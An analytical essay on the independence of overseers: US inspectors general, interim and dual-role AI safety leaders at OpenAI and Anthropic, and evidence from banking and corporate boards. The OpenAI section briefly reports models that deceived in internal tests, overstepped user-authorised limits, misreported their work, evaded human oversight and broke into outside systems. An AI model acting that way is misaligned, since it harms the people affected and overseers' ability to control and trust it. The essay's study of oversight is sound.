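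GAO's *Inspectors General* (2018) covered the 64 offices then active under the Inspector General Act. The president appoints half of the inspectors, with the Senate's consent. The agency head, often a board or commission, appoints the other half, so an acting inspector who wants one of those jobs has to impress the head of the agency she audits. Agency heads may also have a say in the president's appointments. One inspector objected that agency heads interviewed candidates before their selection, and suggested a courtesy meeting instead.

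The law at the time protected permanent inspectors better than acting ones. Anyone removing a permanent inspector had to give Congress written reasons at least 30 days beforehand. That requirement did not apply to acting inspectors, although they had the same statutory powers. Acting inspectors could stay in the job after the Vacancies Act's time limit, because the Act exempts inspectors general from the rule that would otherwise end their authority.

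An acting inspector could remain a candidate for the permanent post for a long time. On 30 September 2017, 12 of the 64 offices had no permanent inspector. Ten of those posts required a presidential nomination, and eight of the ten had no nominee. The Interior Department had gone without a permanent inspector for five years and nine months. The president nominated its acting inspector in June 2015, and a Senate committee held a hearing that October, but the Senate returned the nomination in January 2017 without confirming or rejecting it. The acting inspector was therefore a formal candidate for the permanent post for almost 19 months while auditing the department.

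One permanent inspector told GAO that agency heads understand the incentive and can use it by leaving the post unfilled, which lets them keep more control over an acting inspector who hopes for promotion. Kinane attributes a similar strategy to presidents, but here the person who benefits from the vacancy is the one being audited.

An agency that neglects the post can benefit from weaker oversight, whatever its motive. The US International Trade Commission, for example, had no permanent inspector for more than three years, until December 2009. An earlier GAO review found that the lack of an appointed inspector and too little money and staff contributed significantly to weak oversight of the commission. GAO recommended giving new commissioners written guidance on the chairman's duty to keep an inspector in post, and the commission adopted the recommendation. The review is better evidence of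 harm than an opinion survey, but it can't separate the effect of the vacancy from the effect of the small budget.

### What the inspectors and their staff reported

In 2017 GAO surveyed three groups about the effects of long vacancies: nine people who had served as acting inspectors in offices with vacancies of more than a year, a random sample of 185 of the 1,218 employees in such offices, and the 52 permanent inspectors then serving, 50 of whom replied. GAO reports response rates of 71 to 100 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent in the survey behind the studies of agency performance.

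Most respondents saw little effect on everyday work, although the staff were less positive than the people who had led them.

| Area | Answers of the nine acting inspectors | Staff who saw harm |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing reports on time | 9 no effect | Almost a quarter |
| Issuing high-visibility or high-risk reports | 9 no effect | Almost a quarter |
| Dealing with high-risk, high-priority issues | 8 no effect, 1 better | Almost a quarter |
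| Getting agency documents on time | 7 no effect, 1 better, 1 worse | About 16% |
| Staff morale | 1 no effect, 3 better, 4 worse, 1 unable to judge | About 36% |

All nine acting inspectors said that their status had made no difference to high-visibility reports, but almost a quarter of the staff thought it had done harm. Some of those staff may only have seen reports come out late, which has many possible causes. The answers on these reports still matter most here, because a candidate who wanted to please an agency would have the most reason to soften them.

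Morale suffered more clearly than the work did, but not everywhere. About 44 per cent of staff saw no effect on morale, and 10 per cent saw an improvement. Twelve employees wrote that morale had been higher under an acting inspector, and one added that productivity had been exceptionally high. A career official who already knew the staff could evidently do better than an outside appointee.

When GAO asked employees about other difficulties, 83 wrote answers, and most described the short time horizon. Nineteen mentioned strategic planning, fifteen uncertainty about the next leader, and twelve staffing problems. Two of the acting inspectors also said they had been reluctant to make changes that a successor might want to reverse, or to reorganise an office that would soon be reorganised again. Only four of the 83 employees raised independence. One, who had worked in several inspectors' offices,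 described "subtle pressures to go along with management" and thought that many acting inspectors end up compromising their principles, though few decide to.

The low number does not prove that pressure on independence was rare. Everyone in an office can see when a promotion has stalled, but few would know if the acting inspector dropped a sensitive audit before it began. GAO also asked about independence in a separate question, so some employees may have seen no need to repeat themselves. On that question, an estimated 16 per cent said acting inspectors were inherently less independent than permanent ones, and 52 per cent said they were not.

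### Independence in fact and in appearance

Forty-nine permanent inspectors answered two questions about the independence of acting inspectors. Thirteen thought acting inspectors were inherently less independent, while 30 did not. But 30 thought they appeared less independent, and 13 disagreed. On each question, six did not take a side.

Their written comments explain much of the difference. Those who saw no inherent problem pointed out that by law an acting inspector has the same powers and must meet the same professional standards as a permanent one. Ten said independence depends on the person, not the title. Several added that acting inspectors usually come from the office's own career staff, who have spent years in a profession that prizes independence. Sixteen inspectors were concerned about appearances because the acting inspector might want the permanent job.

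The appearance of bias does harm even if the acting inspector is honest. One permanent inspector observed that people looking for fault can always claim that a candidate is "pulling punches" to improve her chances, though the inspector thought the claim was usually false. Readers outside the office can't tell a clean report on a well-run agency from a lenient report on a bad one. If they know the inspector wants the agency's support, they have reason to discount both. A well-run agency then gets less benefit from a favourable report it has earned, and Congress loses a source it could have relied on.

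A few comments come close to comparing the candidate with the retiree. Two of the acting inspectors had ruled themselves out of the permanent job, at least partly to protect their independence, and one had repeatedly told agency managers and Congress so. In another response, an employee said the office got more done under an acting inspector than under the inspectors before and after, and credited his or her investigative background and "lack of interest in further political appointment." Another employee described an acting inspector who was going through the nomination process and avoided anything controversial or unpopular with staff. A candidate may therefore go easy on her own office as well as on the agency, since complaints from either could damage her prospects.

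These accounts fit the incentive argument, but GAO did not check the merits of individual comments and warned that they might not be representative. One employee thought, to the contrary, that an acting inspector had felt a need to show the agency how much power the office had, which caused conflict that outlasted the vacancy. Others thought the agency's attitude was a bigger problem than the inspector's. One permanent inspector said that officials are more willing to challenge an audit when they know its author is temporary, and another said that an agency had paid little attention to the office's recommendations until a permanent leader arrived. In those cases, the acting inspector might be fully independent and still achieve less.

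Of the 12 permanent inspectors who suggested ways to protect independence, seven asked for faster appointments and only one proposed making acting inspectors ineligible for the permanent post. A ban would remove the $400,000 penalty in the example, because acting inspectors would have no chance of promotion to lose. But it would also exclude people who had already shown they could do the job, and might discourage ambitious deputies from stepping in. Another inspector proposed a public statement of whether the acting inspector was under consideration. That would leave the incentive in place but let readers take it into account.

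### Why acting inspectors' own answers are weak evidence

Eight of the nine acting inspectors said their acting status had not threatened their independence, in fact or appearance. The ninth said an acting inspector who lobbied for the permanent job might appear less independent. Their answers deserve some weight, since they knew the pressures on them best. But an inspector who admitted a threat to her independence would have cast doubt on every report she had signed. Two of the nine had since become permanent inspectors, and they had particular reason not to suggest that they had won their posts by going easy on an agency.

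An acting inspector might also be biased without knowing it. Auditors choose among many possible subjects, and there is nearly always a respectable reason to postpone a difficult one. A candidate who leaves an awkward investigation for a permanent inspector may sincerely believe she is being considerate to her successor. If so, she could truthfully deny any bias and still be biased. For the same reason, interviews in which former acting leaders of other agencies said they had not hesitated are weaker evidence.

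The survey also missed some of the people most likely to speak freely. Fourteen acting inspectors met GAO's criteria, but GAO did not survey the four who had retired or left the government. These four no longer needed the goodwill of an agency or a president, although they might still have wanted to defend their records. GAO left out a fifth inspector, at the National Reconnaissance Office, because of concerns about sensitive personal information.

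Nine answers would prove little even if all were accurate. If one acting inspector in five softened an important report to please the agency, a random sample of nine would include none of them about 13 per cent of the time (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). GAO's nine were also not a random sample, because they came only from long vacancies. Acting inspectors who serve for only a few months, when a decision about the permanent job is close, may be under more pressure.

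The staff survey is more informative because its respondents had watched acting inspectors at work and didn't have to defend their own conduct. But it combined staff who had worked for candidates with staff who had worked for acting inspectors with no interest in promotion. If the argument from incentives is right, the harm should be concentrated in the first group, and an average across both will understate it. GAO asked for opinions, but a better study would examine whether candidates opened fewer sensitive investigations or published fewer critical findings than non-candidates in similar agencies.

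The survey results make it unlikely that acting inspectors routinely abandon their duties. They are much weaker evidence on whether inspectors who want the permanent job lean slightly towards the agency in close cases, which is all that the incentive argument implies.

### Saachi Jain and the shelved release

Heads of safety at AI companies have fewer protections than inspectors general have under the Inspector General Act. A private developer's executives typically choose its head of safety, and no general statute requires them to tell a legislature when they replace an interim head.

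In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at the company, became interim head, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which relied on a report in Wired. Jain would report to Mia Glaese, whose new post covered both research and safety. Glaese therefore had a stake in the progress of the models that Jain's teams assessed.

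The pace of work gave Jain many chances to disappoint her superiors. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. At that pace, an interim head who serves for six months may face several release decisions before the company decides whether to give her the permanent post. Chen also said that safety staff would have an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions, which could make it easier for them to object before a release date is fixed.

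On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Jain publicly explained that the model had improved in some respects, including "laziness", but fell short on staying within the limits users had authorised and on accurately reporting its work to them. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had been more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor.

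Jain was interim head in July, but in September the Irish Times called her "head of safety systems", as did Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI may have given her the permanent job during the eleven weeks in between, or the journalists may have dropped the word "interim". The Irish Times did not report a promotion. The two articles covered the same announcement within a day of each other and could easily have taken the title from the same statement, so their agreement adds little. The date of any permanent appointment is unknown.

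This uncertainty limits what her case can show. If OpenAI had already made her permanent when it shelved the model, she had no appointment left to win. If she was still interim, she had a candidate's incentive only if she wanted the permanent job, and none of these reports says whether she did.

It is also unclear how much of the decision to withhold the model was Jain's. She explained OpenAI's reasons, which is a form of accountability, but the reports attribute the decision to the company. She may have pressed for it, agreed with others who did, or just been the right person to explain the technical reasons.

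Shelving the model would not obviously have hurt Jain's chances of appointment. It had a commercial cost, since the release was due in October and the company's developer conference was about to begin. But earlier that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures. The company was also under scrutiny because its models had broken into outside systems, and it apologised to Australia for one such breach at about the same time. Executives in that position might well have welcomed a strict recommendation, so blocking the release could have raised her chances.

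The episode reveals little about any interim head's independence, because her superiors were also worried about the model. Suppose an observer initially thinks she is equally likely to be fully independent or inclined to follow her superiors. Suppose also that an independent head would support shelving a model with these faults 90 per cent of the time, and a compliant one 70 per cent of the time. After seeing her support the decision, the observer should put the chance that she is independent at 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.35), or about 56 per cent. If her superiors had been determined to release the model, and a compliant head would have supported shelving it only 10 per cent of the time, her support would raise the figure to 90 per cent.

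The case shows that a company can withhold a model on safety grounds soon after putting an interim head in charge of safety, which rules out only the strongest version of the worry. To judge Jain's independence, an observer would also need to know about the releases that went ahead. OpenAI has warned that its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, can at times evade human oversight. What Jain advised about that model, and whether anyone overruled her, would be better evidence than a decision that her superiors had their own reasons to support.

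## One person responsible for both safety and development

Someone who runs both safety and model development has a competing interest for as long as she holds both posts, whereas an interim head of safety has an interest in winning the permanent job only until it is filled.

A person responsible for safety has a conflict of duties when another job, current or past, gives her a reason to prefer one answer about whether a model is safe, or means she has to review her own decisions. Either problem can occur without the other. A sales director who also signs safety reports has a reason to want models released, but she did not design them. A researcher who designed a model's training and then moved to a safety job on a fixed salary gains nothing from the model's release, but she has to judge her own choices. A head of safety who also manages the company's offices has neither problem, although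 she may be short of time.

### The argument against combining the posts

The argument about incentives has six steps:

1. A head of development does well when models are capable and come out on schedule.
2. A safety finding can delay a model or stop it.
3. Someone who holds both posts therefore pays for an adverse safety finding in her other job.
4. When evidence is ambiguous, people tend to read it in the way that suits them, often without noticing.
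5. Safety tests of advanced models often give ambiguous results.
6. She will therefore approve some models that she would have delayed if she had held only the safety post.

A developer's account supports the fifth step. Anthropic (2026), explaining why it had rewritten its safety framework, described a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says that it cautiously added the safeguards in these cases, so ambiguity doesn't always favour the developer.

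The third step depends on how the company rewards people. If the board would dismiss a head of development for releasing a dangerous model, she has a reason to be careful in both jobs. That reason is weaker when most of the harm would fall on people outside the company or appear years later, while a missed release date is obvious within a week.

Combining the posts also creates a problem even when the person holding them is unbiased. If two people hold the posts and disagree about a release, the chief executive hears both sides. A person who holds both weighs the arguments privately and sends up a single recommendation, so nobody above her learns how close the decision was. The chief executive of every company is responsible for both safety and development, but companies differ in how far below the chief executive one person still holds both duties.

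### Information, timing and standing

Defenders of combining the two roles reply that a senior developer has better information. She knows how the model was built, which tests it nearly failed and which results her colleagues distrust. This is a real advantage, but it has to be weighed against the problems she can miss when reviewing her own work.

Suppose a model has 100 safety flaws. Half are slips, such as a wrongly labelled dataset, and half come from a mistaken assumption about how the model would behave. A separate reviewer finds 70 per cent of each kind and misses 30 flaws. The developer finds 90 per cent of the slips but only 20 per cent of the other flaws, because she still believes the assumption. She misses 5 + 40 = 45. If only ten of the flaws came from the mistaken assumption, she would miss 9 + 8 = 17. At these detection rates, she misses fewer flaws than the separate reviewer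 if mistaken assumptions cause less than about 29 per cent of them. Self-review is therefore reasonably good at catching familiar errors but poor at catching dangers that nobody on the project expected, which safety frameworks mainly exist to find.

A senior developer also takes part in decisions earlier. A separate safety team may first see a model when it is nearly finished and a delay is expensive, whereas someone who helps plan the training can make changes while they still cost little. But a company can invite safety staff to planning meetings without having them report to someone who runs research. Any reviewer involved early also helps shape the plan, so someone who joined later still needs to check the result.

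Standing is the hardest advantage to reproduce. Engineers may ignore a specialist they barely know, but they will probably stop a training run if a founder of the company tells them to. A founder is also harder to remove for an unwelcome decision. However, her standing also makes her approvals difficult to challenge. A junior tester who thinks the founder has approved a dangerous model has to contradict one of the most powerful people in the company. The standing also belongs to the founder rather than the role, so a less eminent successor would have the same conflict of interest without that advantage.

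### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both known holders of the post were co-founders with senior technical jobs. According to AI Productivity, chief science officer Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish in October 2024, when the second version of the policy took effect, and McCandlish remained chief technology officer. Anthropic was also recruiting someone to work on responsible scaling under the officer.

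Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model was safely below a danger threshold, whether its safeguards were good enough, and whether to deploy it. The officer could also act alone to order a full assessment of a model that did not otherwise need one, or to hold back further training of a model that was just under a threshold. He reviewed major contracts for consistency with the policy, interpreted its unclear passages and oversaw the resources allocated to it.

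Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed what the officer has to decide. Under the earlier policy, if a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would apply specified safeguards, and would restrict the model if it could not. The new policy centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the overall danger from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also dropped its implied promise to pause when it could not keep risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called this the change that worried them most, although they had already doubted that the company would pause.

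The new rules have a mixed effect on an officer responsible for both safety and development. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old rules discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. An officer who also led research would have felt that pressure more than most, and the new rules relieve some of it. But the officer now has to weigh risks against benefits, which takes much more judgement than comparing a model with a threshold and so gives a competing interest more room to influence the decision.

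Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The table compares the officer's position before the rewrite with his position under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that can elect most of the company's directors.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's task | Reduce catastrophic risk, mainly through the policy | Implement the policy |
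| Joint decisions with the chief executive | Whether a model is below a threshold or has the required safeguards, and whether to deploy it | Whether the risk assessment is adequate, and any development or deployment that follows |
| When the board and Trust hear of the decision | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after approval |
| Serious breaches of the policy | The officer must tell the board | The company must tell the board |
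| Where staff report breaches | To the officer, with a route to the board if the report concerns him | To the officer or an executive who does not report to him, with a board member receiving reports about him |

Version 3.4 does not include the officer's two solo powers in its duties or procedures. He still shares the final decision with the chief executive, but the procedure does not specify what happens if they disagree. Each has a veto if both must approve, but the officer is closer to a senior adviser if the chief executive's view prevails.

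Anthropic has added some checks outside the two men's control. The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report when the decision to proceed rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models make the world dangerous anyway and Anthropic's add little risk. Executives who want to release a model will find that argument tempting, so it makes sense to take the decision away from them. But the policy does not specify who judges whether a decision rests largely on that argument, and if the chief executive and the officer do, they control when the check applies.

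The requirements for outside review are firmer. Under changes that Anthropic (2026) made in April, the Trust can request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. The company must also commission a review when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report leaves out too much, so no one of them can prevent that finding. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has separately begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees'. Williams and Freund wrote that without more independent review, the company would be "grading its own homework". They wanted something simpler, such as board approval before the company deploys any model above a certain level of capability.

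Kaplan was still chief science officer in November 2026, responsible for technical research, evaluating models and reducing risk, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). The profile does not mention the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, which the policy assigns to "a designated member of staff" without naming anyone. Kaplan probably still holds the post, because Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor. If so, he is responsible for the research, for testing what it produces, and then for deciding whether the tests were good enough.

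International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists Kaplan and McCandlish among the seven founders who will together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. This makes the officer unusually hard to push aside. But a founder's wealth and reputation usually depend on the company's success, whereas the Trust's five members have no financial interest in it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. Neither runs Anthropic's research, so they are better placed than the officer to judge his decisions, if they hear about them in time.

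There is little public evidence about how the combined post has worked. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Omitting them makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. A conflict of duties would encourage errors of this kind, and McCandlish was running both technology and the policy at about that time. But such mistakes also happen in new testing programmes without a conflict of duties, and Anthropic published these itself, judging that they had posed minimal risk. The lapses would be more informative about the combined post if a comparable company with a separate officer had published its own.

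### OpenAI's merger of safety and research

OpenAI combined the duties one level above the head of safety. In July 2026, a reorganisation made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems and put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, as vice president of research and safety. According to Gizmodo, Glaese was already head of alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. OpenAI therefore gave a safety researcher wider duties, which is less worrying than giving the safety teams to someone who had only worked on products.

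Mark Chen justified the change by saying that safety staff would have an earlier say in launches and that the faster pace of work had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes unnamed critics who object that a safety team inside research is less independent than one that reports separately, and has less leverage to delay or block a product.

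Chen's point about timing supports early access for safety staff more than it supports a shared boss, since safety staff could attend the same meetings while reporting to someone else. Coordination is the better argument for the merger. Two departments that share staff and computers will argue over them, and one vice president can settle those arguments quickly, without waiting for the chief executive. But the departments will also disagree about whether a model is safe to release. If Glaese settles those disagreements too, people above her may never hear that her safety teams wanted a delay.

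How much this matters depends on facts that OpenAI has not made public, including how it judges Glaese's performance and whether the head of safety systems can take concerns to someone above her. The history gives some grounds for concern. The Next Web counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. The company had also closed three teams concerned with long-term safety since May 2024, two of them when their leaders left. Gizmodo mocked the turnover but found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster, and thought that a young industry might still be working out where safety checks belong.

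GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved about two months after the merger, but this does not test the critics' claim about leverage, because Jain's superiors were also worried about the model.

### Where other fields draw the line

Older professions have rules on which second jobs are acceptable for someone who monitors an organisation from within. These rules offer tests for AI oversight posts, though they are not evidence that separating the jobs works.

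The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to have a data protection officer, who monitors how they handle personal data. Article 38(6) allows the officer to do other work if it does not create a conflict of interests. The EU's Court of Justice explained this limit in *X-FAB Dresden* (C-453/21) in February 2023. A German company had dismissed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. The court held that a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties include deciding the purposes and methods of processing personal data. It left national courts to apply this test case by case, based on the organisation's structure and rules.

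Germany's Federal Labour Court decided in June 2023 that the posts of works council chair and data protection officer were generally incompatible, because a works council makes its own decisions about the personal data it uses. The chair of a works council has no commercial reason to neglect privacy and may have good reasons to protect it. The test is therefore whether someone would have to review their own decisions, regardless of their motives.

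Banking has a stricter rule. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, says in *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) that a bank's chief risk officer should have no management or financial responsibility for any business line or revenue-generating function. In principle, the officer should not hold another senior executive post either. The committee calls holding two such posts "dual hatting" and accepts it only where it is unavoidable, as in a small bank, and the roles are compatible. The officer should also have direct access to the board or its risk committee, which should approve the officer's appointment or dismissal.

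In American health care, compliance officers check that hospitals and other providers follow the rules on matters such as billing. The health department's Office of Inspector General advises in its voluntary *General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) that compliance officers should report to the chief executive or the board, should not lead or report to the legal or finance department, and should not be responsible for delivering care or submitting bills. A small practice may instead give the job to someone who also has other duties.

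The table applies each test, on the assumption that Kaplan is still the Responsible Scaling Officer.

| Test | Anthropic's officer | OpenAI's vice president of research and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection: does the other job decide the purposes and methods of what the holder monitors? | Probably yes, to the extent that the chief science officer directs how the company develops models | Probably yes, because she leads research as well as safety |
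| Banking: does the holder run a revenue-generating function or hold another senior executive post? | Yes to the executive post; research is not a sales department, but it makes the product | The same problem, within a single post |
| Health care: does the holder deliver the service, or report to someone who does? | Yes, if developing models is the equivalent of delivering care | Yes, and so does the head of safety systems, who reports to her |

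Both posts would probably fail all three tests. The exceptions for small organisations would not help, since neither company is short of money or staff. Anthropic's arrangement also lacks one of banking's protections, because the governance rules in its policy give the board no stated role in appointing or removing the officer.

The comparison is imperfect because the officers in these fields mainly monitor and advise, while the Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases. That makes him more like a bank executive who approves large loans than the risk officer who checks them. It is reasonable for people who make such decisions to know the business well. On this view, Kaplan's two posts are acceptable if someone else does the independent checking, and the weakness at Anthropic is that the policy gives the main approving and monitoring roles to the same person.

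### Evidence from banks and boards

Most of the relevant evidence comes from banks before and during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large US bank holding companies. During the crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have less exposure to extreme losses in the next.

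Their index gives as much weight to standing as to separation. It includes whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, whether he was among the best-paid people in the bank, and how his pay compared with the chief executive's. The result therefore partly supports defenders of combined posts, who say a safety official needs to be important enough for others to obey. It also shows that a bank can give someone that standing without putting him in charge of trading.

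In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. This result is the closest to the critics' objection at OpenAI, although it concerns whom the officer reports to and not whether the officer has a second job. In both studies, cautious banks may have chosen strong risk officers and also avoided bad loans for other reasons.

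A much larger body of research covers company chairs, who lead the board that supervises the chief executive. In many companies the chief executive is also the chair, which is an unusually clear case of self-review. Dan Dalton and colleagues (1998) combined 31 studies of board leadership, covering 69 samples and 12,915 observations, and found little evidence that separating the two posts was systematically related to financial performance. But a company can make good profits while its board overlooks serious dangers, so the finding is weak evidence about safety.

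Appointing a separate officer can even increase risk. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that large US banks increased their use of risky new derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. They suggest that the officers tried to maximise returns within the rules, and that other managers policed themselves less once somebody else was in charge of risk. Model developers might also police themselves less if another department were solely responsible for safety. This is a better reason for OpenAI's merger than the ones Chen gave.

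## Two compatible posts and too little time

A head of safety who also manages her company's offices has no conflict of duties, but she may still do the safety job badly because leases and repairs take up hours she needs for test results. Asking whether a capable deputy would solve the problem usually shows whether it is a lack of time or a conflict of duties. A deputy could help the head of safety catch up on her safety work, but a head of research who decides whether to approve her own models would still have a reason to approve them, however many deputies she had.

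Two posts can have the same aim and still compete for one person's time. Arvind Raman's posts at NIST and CAISI both exist to improve measurement, but he has one working week for the two of them. Jared Kaplan's research post at Anthropic may divide his loyalties as well as his time.

The shortage of time is unlikely to affect all of the person's work equally. Work with a deadline, or with someone waiting for it, usually gets done first, and much of the most useful oversight has neither. Nobody complains if the head of safety doesn't reread last month's incident logs or question a test that every model has passed. She will probably keep signing the reports people send her but stop looking for problems that nobody has reported.

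The main objection is that a second post can bring access and influence that matter more than the lost hours. Suppose a full-time overseer finds ten serious problems a year and persuades her organisation to fix three. She then takes a second job advising its chief executive. She now finds only six problems a year, but the organisation fixes four of them because the chief executive trusts her.

The organisation could instead have kept her full time and asked someone else the chief executive trusted to present her findings. If that person were equally persuasive, the organisation would fix two-thirds of ten problems, or about seven. The case for the second post is therefore strongest when the influence depends on her own expertise, so that someone who hadn't done the tests would be much less convincing.

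### How half the hours can mean six times the delay

Suppose a developer has one safety reviewer. Reviews arrive at random, two a month on average, and she can finish five a month if she works full time. She is busy only 40 per cent of the time, so her manager might reasonably give her a second job for half the week. Her capacity would fall to 2.5 reviews a month, which is still more than the two that arrive.

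The average time from a review's arrival to its completion is:

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

When she works full time, this is 1 ÷ (5 − 2), or a third of a month, about 10 days. At half time it is 1 ÷ (2.5 − 2), or two months, which is six times as long.

The formula comes from two relationships. Write *W* for the average time in months, *a* for arrivals a month and *c* for capacity. A new review waits until she finishes the reviews already with her, and then she does it. If she has *L* reviews on average and each takes 1/*c* of a month, then *W* = (*L* + 1)/*c*. The average number of reviews with her also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays, so *L* = *aW*. (Similarly, a hotel that admits 20 guests a day for three nights each has 60 guests.) Substituting the second equation into the first gives *cW* = *aW* + 1, so *W* = 1/(*c* − *a*).

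When the reviewer works half time, a new review has four others ahead of it on average. Each review takes 0.4 of a month, so all five take two months. The new review waits for 48 days, and the reviewer then spends 12 days on it, working half-days. A full-time reviewer would start it after 4 days and finish it in 6 more.

The waits are long because random arrivals come in bunches. Three reviews may arrive in one week and none for the next month, and she can't use the quiet month to work ahead because the next reviews haven't arrived yet. Her apparently idle time let her clear the bunches. The less of it she has, the more a small increase in arrivals lengthens the waits.

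| Reviews arriving each month | Average time, full-time reviewer | Average time, half-time reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 days | 20 days |
| 2 | 10 days | 2 months |
| 2.25 | 11 days | 4 months |
| 2.4 | 12 days | 10 months |
| 2.5 | 12 days | No stable average |
| 3 | 15 days | No stable average |

When 2.5 reviews arrive a month, they take up all of the half-time reviewer's capacity, and the formula divides by zero. She can keep up only if she is never idle. She has no spare time to make up for quiet spells, so the expected backlog keeps growing. At three a month, it grows by about half a review every month even if she is never idle.

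The formula assumes that reviews arrive independently, that she never abandons one, and that the time each takes varies widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took the same time, the averages would be 8 days at full time and 36 at half time, a smaller gap but still more than fourfold. Real reviews may also arrive more bunched together than the formula assumes, since developers often hurry to release models when a competitor does, and that would lengthen the waits.

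A frontier developer is unlikely to let a finished model wait two months for a signature, so the reviewer will more likely shorten the review. To keep the average at 10 days while working half time, she would have to finish five reviews a month again, and so spend half as many hours on each. Better access through her second job might make her quicker, but it would have to halve the work in each review to make up for the lost hours. Outsiders would see every review arrive on time and might never learn how much she had left out.

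### Overcommitted company directors

Researchers have had many chances to study this problem among company directors. An outside director, who sits on the board but does not work for the company, may serve on several boards at once. The director has the same duty on each board, to supervise the managers, so the main conflict between the seats is over the director's time.

Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani, in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2006), studied 508 large US industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. They called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards had lower market values relative to their assets and were less profitable. Busy boards were less likely to respond to poor results by replacing the chief executive, which is the finding closest to safety oversight. When a busy outside director left, the company's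 share price tended to rise. When a director became busy by joining another board, the share prices of the companies the director already served tended to fall.

Stephen Ferris, Murali Jagannathan and Adam Pritchard had reached the opposite conclusion in *Too Busy to Mind the Business?* (2003), a study of more than 3,000 US companies. They found no sign that directors with several seats avoided committee work or that their companies faced more securities fraud lawsuits, and they argued against limiting the number of seats. The two studies' findings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions, because a director can sit on a committee and still read its papers badly, and fraud suits are too rare to reveal most lapses in attention.

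Companies choose their directors, which could bias the results of both studies. Good directors attract more offers, which would make busy boards look better than they are. Struggling companies may have to accept directors who have little time, which would make busy boards look worse. Later researchers therefore looked for events that changed a director's workload for reasons unrelated to the company under study.

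*Distracted Directors* (2014), by Antonio Falato, Dalida Kadyrzhanova and Ugur Lel, uses deaths to study what happens when directors have less time. When a director or chief executive dies, some of the surviving board members take on more committee work. Many of them also sit on the board of a second company, where nothing has changed except that one director has less time. Share prices fell at second companies whose directors had taken on the extra work, but not at those whose directors had sat on the same board as the person who died without taking it on. This comparison makes grief and the loss of a contact unlikely explanations for the fall. The study measures what investors expected, though, not whether the directors later missed anything.

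For *How Valuable Are Independent Directors?* (2019), Ronald Masulis and Emma Jincheng Zhang identified events likely to distract a director, such as a crisis at another company where the director had duties, or an illness. About a fifth of independent directors were seriously distracted in a typical year. Those directors attended fewer board meetings and resigned more often. Companies with more of them lost value, made worse acquisitions and had lower-quality accounts. The damage was greater where the distracted directors held important monitoring roles.

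Reducing the number of posts a director holds also seems to help. Roie Hauser, in *Busy Directors and Firm Performance* (2018), studied directors who lost a board seat because a merger abolished the board. The companies they still served became more profitable, and the directors became more likely to join committees there.

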